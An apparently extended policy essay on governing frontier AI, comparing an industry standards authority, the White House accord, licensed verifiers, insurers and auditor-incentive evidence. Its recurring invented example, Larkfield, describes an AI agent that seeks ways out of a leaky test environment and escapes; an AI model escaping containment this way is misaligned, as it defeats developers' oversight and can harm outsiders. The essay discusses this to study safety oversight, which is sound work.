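| **Can a company appeal to the government?** | Yes, to the SEC and then a court | No | No government body has a role |
| **Which public regulator stands behind it?** | The SEC, which supervises it | The NRC, which regulates the plants separately | None |

Hassabis's original proposal was close to FINRA, with the important difference that FINRA doesn't test products before firms can sell them. The reported authority still takes FINRA as its model but would have none of its legal powers. Its relationship to government looks more like INPO's, but it would lack INPO's main strength unless its founders decide to send experts into each company to see how people work. So far the plan describes an organisation that writes standards and approves others to check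 compliance.

Under the reported plan, the developers' own organisation would certify the auditors who examine developers, a job that the regulatory market proposal and now California's SB 813 give to government. A company could then hire an auditor certified by the industry without checking whether the state would have approved that auditor.

### What federal supervision would add

Developers could create the authority much faster without the government. Three companies can agree on an incident-reporting form in a few weeks, and they would probably learn something useful from it even if no other developer joined.

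It would also make the authority much easier to ignore. A broker that FINRA expels may have to close, but a developer that left the authority could release its next model immediately. Members could sign contracts allowing the authority to fine them, but these would bind only the companies that signed. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough.

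Nobody outside the industry could reject a weak standard. The plan has no supervising agency to which independent scientists could object that a test was too easy before it took effect. They could only publish their criticism, which the authority's board could ignore.

Federal supervision would not be simple to add later. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, which helps explain why the administration's draft reportedly assigned it the supervision. But the SEC supervises people who sell securities, and its staff have little reason to know how to test a model for dangerous biological capabilities. A president might persuade developers to join an AI body, but requiring them to join would probably take an act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this difficulty by having the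 Commerce Department license separate verifiers.

### The cartel objection

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails. In remarks quoted by The Straits Times, he disputed who should write the rules, which companies can take part, and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

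Gomez runs a competitor, so he has his own interest here, but his objection is serious. Safety rules often carry costs that don't depend on a company's size. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with $200 million would spend 10 percent. Large companies could find such a rule worth supporting even if it did nothing for safety. According to Ya Libnan, Sacks made a similar complaint about Amodei's later proposals for legislation, calling them "regulatory capture", meaning regulation shaped to suit the companies it covers.

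Hassabis had partly anticipated this. Models below the frontier would be exempt, so a startup would have no obligations until it built a very capable model. Any organisation could enter by meeting the benchmarks, and open-source developers would have seats on the board. The exemption carries a risk, since a smaller model can also be dangerous if people can download it and remove its safeguards.

These answers work less well for a company that is catching up. If Cohere built a frontier model, it would have to submit the model to a body founded by its strongest rivals, who would also have helped decide which models count as frontier models. A broker in that position could appeal to the SEC, but under the reported plan Cohere would have no comparable body to appeal to.

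The founders could answer much of the objection by giving up control of the standards. The Council on Foreign Relations experts recommend that developers pay for shared testing tools, but that only money from outside the industry be used to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Cohere would presumably find that easier to accept. It has already signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with OpenAI and Anthropic, promising to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google hadn't signed it. Gomez's stated objection seems to be to who owns the rules.

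OpenAI concedes in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. The company could still defend the authority as a stopgap until governments act, but that defence gets weaker the longer the authority operates alone.

### Antitrust law

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini took the cartel argument to federal court in California. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed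 Amodei's essay.

The plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow down for safety. They object to what they call a "shortcut" that replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They would still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and three executives publicly praising a rival's essay may not amount to one.

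A standards body could do a great deal without affecting pace, which is what the lawsuit is about. US courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against any harm to competition, but they are far more suspicious when rivals agree to produce less or to hold back a better product. A common form for reporting incidents should therefore carry little legal risk. A common test carries more, particularly if members agree not to release a model that fails it, because the test then determines what customers can buy.

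Some of the developers' proposals go further. According to 24.kg's *OpenAI призывает принять единый стандарт безопасности в сфере ИИ*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits that developers would promise not to exceed until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such limits may be sensible for safety, but they would also be an agreement among competitors about how good their products may become. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would raise the same problem if companies arranged it privately.

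Amodei and Altman disagreed about how much protection they needed. Amodei wrote that the government should at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed an exemption or a new law to start work. Altman is probably right about shared testing methods, and Amodei's caution makes more sense for any discussion of pace.

Supervision by a federal agency could also help here. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to fixed commissions on share trades, because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. An AI body would need similar legislation to make the same argument. A purely private authority would have to defend each agreement on its merits, and its lawyers might reasonably advise it not to discuss pace at all.

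### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The accord is one page long and contains four layers of checks, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes:

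1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls operate properly.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

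Unlike the Standards Authority, the accord requires no new organisation. Its four layers leave the choice of auditor with the company, so the developer would pay an auditor who needs no licence. The auditor would also check controls that the company designed itself. The audit that legislators cut from SB 53 had the same gap.

The signatories promised to "meet regularly to establish standards", and those standards might eventually fill that gap. If the authority exists by then, it would be an obvious place to write them. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise their own antitrust concerns.

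The board committee is probably the most useful part of the plan. At Peach Bottom, INPO's president took his doubts to a committee of the utility's board only after the government had shut the plant. A committee that regularly heard from an auditor could learn of a problem much earlier, but this would help only if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". That helps explain why Meta and Nvidia could sign, even though their chief executives had reportedly helped stop the executive order.

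A public promise can still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised its audits under the accord but never ordered any might give the agency a good case. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", so developers can't assume he would welcome a private standards body.

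The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Amodei takes a similar view. On 30 November he called for legislation on audits, embedded evaluators and the power to block releases, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

### Larkfield signs up

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer with the leaky test environment, volunteers its next model for testing under Hassabis's original plan. The testers might notice that the model looks for ways out when it gets stuck. They probably wouldn't find the bad network rule, because they would be testing the model and not the company's network.

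The accord suits this fault much better, since one of its stated aims is to prevent unintended access to technical systems. Larkfield's internal team would have a clear duty to fix the network, and the two engineers would know whom to tell. If the manager still insisted on releasing the model first, the team could go to the board committee, which might well be enough. But if the directors sided with the manager, Larkfield would have broken only a promise, and perhaps nobody outside the company would know.

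The Standards Authority might help other developers more than it helps Larkfield. Its reporting rules could cover an agent's escape even when nobody gets hurt, which California's definition of a critical safety incident probably doesn't. Engineers at other developers could then check their own networks for the mistake that let the agent escape, whether or not Larkfield had postponed its release.

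## Independence from the developers under review

A developer can gain influence over its reviewer by owning it, choosing it, paying it, offering its staff jobs, or controlling what it examines and reports. A reviewer can be free of one kind of influence and very exposed to another. Utilities own INPO, for example, but no single utility can dismiss an INPO team. A licensed verifier may have no developer among its owners but still get most of its income from a single developer.

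### How the two designs score

| | Industry-owned peer body | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Weak: the members own it, and their executives may run its board | Strong, if the licence keeps developers from owning it |
| **Selection** | Strong: the association picks the team | Weak: the developer usually picks the verifier |
| **Payment** | Fairly strong with many members, weaker with few | Weak: the client pays its own verifier |
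| **Careers** | Weak for reviewers on loan, better for permanent staff | Mixed: the verifier employs its own staff, but developers are their obvious next employers |
| **Control over what the reviewer examines and reports** | Fairly strong: the association sets the scope, but members decide together what outsiders may see | Weak under a private contract, strong if the law guarantees access and reporting |

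The peer body's score for payment depends on how many members it has. INPO has 22 members, so the average member pays less than 5 percent of the dues. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic split the cost of their planned authority equally, each would pay a third, and the authority would have to take any founder's threat to leave seriously.

The prospect of industry jobs threatens reviewers' independence in both designs. A reviewer on loan to a peer body goes back to the industry afterwards, and a verifier's employee may hope for a better-paid job with the client. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. California's AB 1405, the companion law on AI auditors, bars auditors from negotiating for or accepting a job with a company while taking part in its audit, according to the bill's digest, which CalMatters reproduces. An earlier text, in ETO AGORA's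 *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also barred them from working for the company for 12 months afterwards. Long bans are a problem in such a small field, because some of the best candidates would rather not become auditors than give up those jobs.

Independence also depends on who controls the review. Developers that give outsiders private access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A verifier with no conflicts of interest is of little use if its contract keeps it away from the part of the company where the risks are. According to an Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that evaluators should have to protect confidential information but otherwise be largely free to publish their concerns, including any about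 the developer's conduct during the review. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right of access, which would be much better than relying on a contract.

### The referee objection

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sets out the main objection to licensed verifiers in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which LawAI republished in 2026. A verifier that wants a developer's repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, and a developer can look for the most lenient verifier. Weil thinks that fear of losing their licence gives verifiers some reason to be strict, but that the pressure to please clients is likely to outweigh it.

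Fathom, which backs the licensed model, relies on the government to revoke the licences of verifiers whose work doesn't hold up. Weil replies that an agency able to check verifiers' technical judgements would have had little reason to outsource the work. Weil overstates this, since supervising verifiers takes fewer experts than replacing them, but verifiers have no reason to fear revocation if nobody in government can recognise a bad assessment.

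Supporters of private verification often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which is widely trusted even though the manufacturers whose products it tests pay it. Weil's explanation is that people who buy a heater don't want it to burn their house down, so the manufacturer gains from a test they trust. An AI model, however, might attack a company that never bought it. Customers may therefore pay for a strict check of whether a model works reliably, but they have much less reason to pay for a check of whether it endangers strangers.

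### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors whom companies choose and pay comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

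The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the existing system as a control group. They made four changes for the treatment group:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, which they had raised for the study.
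3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, at the same places and without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

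Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of control plants, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with independent readings.

The control group's audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they looked plausible and gave the regulator no reason to act.

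Auditors in the treatment group were about 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come just from better firms joining the treatment group. False reporting continued, though. Treatment auditors still placed 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

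The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few control plants with extreme readings account for part of the effect, which falls to 0.11 if readings are capped at the 99th percentile. The researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

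Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its most severe penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 percent of the time when its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when a plant was less than 50 percent over. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

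### Which change did the work

Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, though it offers weaker evidence about two of them. Reported pollution in the treatment group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at control plants if they had recently had a back-check, which the researchers treat as tentative evidence that checking mattered by itself.

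The experiment did not separately estimate the effects of random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, even if a central fund paid the fee. An auditor assigned by the regulator could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and might skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them. The experiment is strong evidence for the package, but it gives a government little reason to expect the same result from the cheapest part alone.

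### A market with a handful of clients

Duflo and colleagues think auditors have poor incentives in every third-party audit market, but warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The conflict of interest could easily be worse in frontier AI. In Gujarat, an auditor that lost one plant had hundreds of others to approach, whereas a frontier verifier with three clients could lose a third of its income if one left. One study that Duflo and colleagues cite compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

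Having few verifiers might help a little, since each would have a more valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument for concentrated markets, but add that recent US history suggests concentration isn't enough without government oversight.

Back-checks are harder to copy for frontier AI because two competent verifiers could honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, whereas two laboratories measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet can expect similar results. If an agency used back-checks to pay verifiers for accuracy, it might end up rewarding them for agreeing with its own experts.

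The agency could avoid some of this difficulty by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI agency could have a developer open a harmless gap in a test environment and see whether the verifier finds it. This would work even with three developers, though it would test only the kinds of fault officials knew how to plant.

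Truthful reports also need a regulator who will act on them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants faced closure, but the FRONTIER Act lists no penalty for ignoring a verifier's recommendation, so better incentives for verifiers might change developers' behaviour very little.

### Four remedies

*Random assignment* removes the reward for leniency most directly, because the developer no longer chooses its verifier. Drawing a new verifier every year would be wasteful in frontier AI, since each one could need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings. Officials would also have to limit the draw to verifiers that know the relevant risks, which might leave only one or two.

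SB 813 doesn't include random assignment, which would make little sense in a voluntary scheme. The FRONTIER Act lets developers hire their own verifiers, but it also lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments, which could serve as a kind of back-check. California's November recommendations came closer to the Gujarat design by suggesting that officials might assign evaluations.

*Pooled fees* separate a verifier's income from any one client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. Contributions would need to be compulsory, or a large developer could threaten to withdraw after a bad report. Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act sets up such a fund. SB 813 only bans payment that depends on the result. In 2008, credit rating agencies similarly agreed with New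 York's attorney general to take payment upfront. Neither rule stops a client from hiring a different verifier or agency next time.

*Rotation* limits how long a verifier can serve one client. It would prevent some overly close relationships, but Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and their reports were still unreliable. A firm known to be lenient could expect another plant to hire it. Rotation also loses the verifier's knowledge of the client, which matters more at an AI company than at a textile plant. SB 813 doesn't require rotation. The Under Secretary could perhaps limit verifiers' terms through the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules.

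*Bans on other business* stop a verifier from going easy on a client to protect a larger contract, such as one for consulting or testing software. US law restricts the other services that auditors and credit rating agencies can sell to companies they assess. SB 813 has no such ban, but the state agency must consider whether an applicant's financial relationships affect its judgement, so the agency could add a ban to its criteria. The FRONTIER Act has conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers, according to PolicyRisk, and these could plausibly cover other services too. A ban seems the easiest of the four remedies to adopt now because it doesn't require officials to run the market, but clients could still end the audit contract itself.

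### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and have the insurers do the checking, rather than have regulators keep trying to repair this relationship. Developers would get no liability shield. An insurer pays the people a developer harms, up to the policy limit, so it loses money if it underestimates the risk. If it charges too much, it loses the client. It could hire the same specialists a verifier would, and refuse cover until the developer fixed a fault.

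Fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, when electricity was new, because they had to pay if an insured building burned down. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. In both cases, the insurers paying for the tests wanted accurate results because mistakes cost them money.

Insurance could work well for Larkfield, the invented developer with the leaky test environment. If an escaped agent damaged a stranger's computer, Larkfield's insurer might have to pay, so an insurer that knew about the fault could insist on the repair before the release. Larkfield would gain little by approaching another insurer, which would face the same claims. Unlike a verifier, an insurer has a reason to be strict even if the government doesn't notice its mistakes.

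It's less clear that insurers are ready to do this. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches and cyberattacks before they had much data on losses, and that they can charge more when they are unsure of the risk.

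Cyber insurance fits his argument poorly, though. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' precautions. Insurers learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it. A legal right to inspect developers, like the one the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers, would probably help insurers do better.

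### Losses too large to insure

An insurer has much less reason to prevent a disaster it can't afford to pay for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insurer has $5 billion and its client has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year (0.001 × $1 trillion). But the insurer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 million (0.001 × $5 billion).

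Now suppose a safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the insurer only $2.5 million. The insurer wouldn't insist on it, and a lower premium wouldn't persuade the developer to buy it.

Weil accepts this limit but expects insurance to help indirectly, because better containment, better security and other precautions against affordable losses also reduce the danger of much larger ones. He gives the Hugging Face breach as an example of a smaller failure that could have been part of a worse one. The argument is convincing for containment but weaker for biological weapons, because a safeguard that stops a chatbot from helping a terrorist may prevent hardly any everyday claims.

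He also proposes several ways to cover or deter larger losses:

- Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damages from a catastrophe that any one of them caused. US nuclear operators already share liability for reactor accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.
- The government could share losses with the private sector, as it does for terrorism. That programme has a cap of $100 billion a year. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.
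- Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. The developer would then pay while it still had money, but a court would have to estimate how close the disaster had been.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make compulsory. Investors would put money into a separate account and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined disaster occurred, investors would lose some or all of what they had put in, and that money would go toward the damage. This would guarantee funds for the damage, but only as much as investors had been willing to risk.

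For the most extreme risks, Weil would require insurers to disclose their assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some direct public oversight. This weakens his claim that the government could supervise insurers without its own AI expertise. The claim would hold for ordinary losses, where officials could check that insurers had enough money, but for catastrophes somebody in government would still have to judge whether a developer was safe.

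### What a peer body can do

Shared liability could also strengthen peer review, because each developer would have money at stake in its rivals' safety. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that shared liability would encourage developers to monitor one another, and perhaps to form a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have done despite competing for clients. Nuclear utilities already link insurance to peer review by letting their collective insurer see INPO's evaluations. An AI mutual would have reason to favor strict reviews, even though the developers owned it.

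A peer body can also reduce its members' influence through its own rules. Hiring permanent staff is the nearest equivalent to a ban on other business, because they have no other employer in the industry to protect. Members' dues would still pay their salaries, however, so an AI association would need developers to commit money for several years to prevent a founding member from cutting its contribution after a bad review.

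Reviewers on loan could stay out of reviews of their own employers. INPO can arrange this easily because it can choose people from more than 20 other companies. In an association of three developers, every reviewer on loan would come from the company under review or one of its direct rivals.

*Outside directors* address the problem of industry ownership if they have real power. INPO's outside advisers can't overrule the chief executives on its board, whereas FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry ones. An AI association could give outsiders a majority on its board and let them appoint its chief executive and approve its budget. Somebody outside the industry would need to appoint these directors for fixed terms, because if developers could replace them at will, they would be in much the same position as a verifier hoping for another contract.

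## Pressure to lower standards

When developers choose the verifier they expect to be most lenient, a practice known as *verifier shopping*, verifiers have to compete on leniency as well as price.

Members of an industry association can't shop like this, because there is only one association. But its standards can still slip, because the members have to agree on them and may settle on whatever the least willing member accepts. If the association demands more, that member may leave, and other companies may decide not to join.

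### When leniency pays

A simple model shows when a verifier gains by going easy on a client. Both the model and its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a verifier has N clients, each worth the same profit, W. It finds a serious fault at one of them. If it is strict, the client leaves with probability q, so strictness costs the verifier qW on average. If it is lenient, the government finds out with probability d and revokes its licence. The verifier then loses all its clients, so leniency costs dNW on average. Leniency pays when qW is greater than dNW, which simplifies to:

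q > d × N

The table shows what this means if the government catches one lenient assessment in ten (d = 0.1).

| | 3 clients | 10 clients |
|---|---|---|
| **Average cost of leniency** | 0.3W | 1.0W |
| **Leniency pays if the chance of losing the client is above** | 30 percent | 100 percent, so never |
| **Detection rate that deters leniency even if the client is certain to leave** | 33 percent | 10 percent |

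Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer with the leaky test environment, is worth $10 million a year to its verifier. The verifier thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Larkfield will leave if it insists on the repair, so insisting costs $5 million on average. Leniency costs $3 million with three clients and $10 million with ten, so the verifier does better by being lenient in the first case and by insisting in the second.

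A verifier may realistically have only three clients because there are so few frontier developers. The government would then have to catch about a third of lenient assessments, which would be hard because experts disagree about what a good assessment looks like.

Ten clients also give less protection than the table suggests. A verifier can lose its licence only once, so if it is already lenient with nine clients, it risks little more by being lenient with the tenth. Suppose it is lenient with all ten, and the government has a separate 10 percent chance of catching it with each one. Its chance of being caught at least once is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If strictness would drive away more than 65 percent of its clients, the verifier does better by being lenient with all of them.

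The chance of losing a client, q, also depends on how strict the other verifiers are. Under a mandate, Larkfield has little reason to leave a strict verifier if all the others are just as strict. Once one verifier becomes lenient, q rises for the rest, and some of them may become lenient too. In a voluntary scheme, Larkfield can also give up its liability shield and go without a verifier, so q may be high even if every verifier is strict.

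### When the regulator hesitates

The model assumes that the government revokes the licence of every verifier it catches. If it revokes only half of those licences, because no other verifier could take over the clients, a 10 percent detection rate deters no better than a 5 percent rate with certain revocation.

New York State has found it easier to act against the garages that test cars' emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) reports that the state revoked 66 testing licences and suspended 109 in 2010. There are thousands of these garages, so most drivers could easily go elsewhere.

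The FRONTIER Act tries to limit hesitation by making revocation compulsory in some cases. But an official would first have to conclude that the verifier had failed, and might be slow to do so for the same reason. Fines would be more credible in a small market because the verifier could keep working, but they would have to be large. If leniency has a 10 percent chance of being detected and strictness has a 50 percent chance of losing the client, a fine deters leniency only if it exceeds five times what the client is worth.

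### Paying verifiers to be vigilant

A government could also pay verifiers, on top of their fees from developers. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of doing so. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread as players copy others who are doing better.

Their model has 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. If it does, it catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time but earns one unit less profit. If it doesn't, it catches none. Companies see how good their regulator is before deciding how to behave. They can always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only when they face a good regulator.

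Unsafe companies develop faster and usually reach the market first, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe competitor.

The government can't tell good regulators from bad ones in advance, so paying them all a flat amount wouldn't change their behaviour. Bova and colleagues tested two alternatives:

- A *bounty incentive* pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company.
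- A *vigilant incentive* always pays the regulator, but the government takes the money back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught.

Bounties, which seem efficient because the government pays only for results, fail completely in the model. Companies behave well when they see a good regulator, so the regulator catches nobody and can't recover the cost of its testing. It stops investing, and companies go back to taking risks. In the long run, no regulator invests in good testing, and companies act as they would without regulators.

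Vigilant incentives do much better because a regulator still gets paid when its clients behave safely. The payment must exceed (r₁ − r₂) / (1 − p²), where r₁ is a bad regulator's profit, r₂ is a good one's, and p is the chance that a bad regulator catches an unsafe company. In the main version of the model, p is zero and the profits differ by one unit, so any payment above one unit is enough. With a payment of 1.2, many regulators invest in good testing. Some still become complacent after a period of good behaviour, and unsafe companies then return.

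A verifier's reputation could reward it for reporting violations, as a bounty would, even if the government never offers one. Bova and colleagues warn against placing more trust in regulators that report more violations, since a regulator could then gain by exaggerating. The FRONTIER Act's revocation rule is closer to a vigilant incentive, because it punishes a verifier for missing a serious problem but not for reporting one.

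### What the model leaves out

The vigilant scheme works partly because, in the model, the government takes back its payment every time a regulator misses an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues accept that this would require the government to understand the latest systems and monitor developers independently. If the government noticed only one miss in ten, a bad regulator would usually keep the money.

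The model also matches companies with regulators, so companies can't shop for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect real companies to pay more to regulators that evaluate them favourably. A payment for vigilance might therefore have to cover the business a strict verifier loses as well as the cost of its tests. They don't model collusion or capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They argue that capturing many private regulators would be harder than capturing one public regulator, but frontier AI may have only a few private regulators.

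They also find that the market does better overall than direct government regulation with the same detection rate. The government deters more unsafe behaviour, but it keeps testing strictly even where society would prefer companies to take risks. Private regulators stop investing when they can't deter anyone, which happens to be useful in those cases.

That comparison depends on what counts as a benefit to society. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, caution is better for society only when the chance of disaster is above one third, because 1.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 1. Without regulators, companies choose caution only when the chance is above about 78 percent. The paper calls the range between these two thresholds the "dilemma zone", where regulation can help.

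A frontier law aims to prevent disasters that kill people outside the company, and a 30 percent chance of one is far too high. Bova and colleagues extend the model to include harm to outsiders and find that, once this harm is large enough, overregulation no longer matters much. They see this as strengthening the case for regulatory markets. But avoiding overregulation was the market's main advantage over direct regulation, and direct regulation prevented more unsafe behaviour. For catastrophic risks, their model therefore seems to favour direct regulation, if the government can test as well as private regulators do.

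### Emissions tests in New York

New York's garages provide some of the best evidence that competition makes private inspectors more lenient. The state fixes the price of an emissions test, so a garage can't offer discounts, but it can attract drivers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer can bring in thousands of dollars in repairs.

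Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 garages and other testing stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles and adjusted for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each extra competitor raised the chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points before these adjustments and 0.09 points after. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with each extra competitor, stations passed roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first competitor made about three times as much difference as the average one.

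Stations with many neighbours could differ from isolated ones in other ways, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, and have no customers to lose. Extra competitors nearby did not make these stations more lenient.

The age of the car provided another check. Mechanics can clear the fault codes stored in a car's computer before a test, and the rules made this much easier with cars from model year 2000 or earlier. Competition raised the pass rate for those cars but had almost no effect on newer ones.

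New stations were stricter than established ones when they had no competitors. But as the number of competitors grew, the new stations' pass rates rose at least three times as fast as those of established stations. A new AI verifier may face similar pressure, since it needs clients before it has a reputation.

New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its inspectors in 2010, some of them undercover, but the stations performed about seven million tests a year. With about one audit for every 1,000 tests, a station could expect most of its lenient tests to go unnoticed.

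A stricter legal standard may not help much when inspectors can manipulate the result. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. Frontier AI evaluations leave far more to the assessor's judgement than a car's emissions test does, so stricter safety requirements could produce better reports without making models safer.

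### A fake hip implant

European medical-device certifiers, called *notified bodies*, resemble licensed AI verifiers more closely. In 2012, more than 70 of them could decide whether a device was fit for sale in Europe. A manufacturer could apply to any of them, including one in another country.

Reporters from the Daily Telegraph and the medical journal BMJ spent ten months testing this system with a fictitious company, according to EPHA's *New scandal over medical devices*. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes reporters posing as representatives of a Chinese device company at a meeting in Seoul. Their product was an invented all-metal hip implant, based on a real one that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide over safety concerns.

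The reporters took the implant to 14 notified bodies in five countries. Their own documents said tests had shown it could release potentially toxic levels of metal into the body. Its design was still judged acceptable, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* says the implant received provisional approval in Slovakia and later in the Czech Republic.

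The certifiers competed on price, speed and the success rates they promised. Their quotes ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study, although hip implants are among the highest-risk devices. An official at ITC, a Czech certifier, told the reporters that ITC was on the manufacturers' side, not the patients'. A Hungarian certifier said its clients rarely, if ever, failed. One certifier's fee depended on whether the product passed, which California's SB 813 would forbid.

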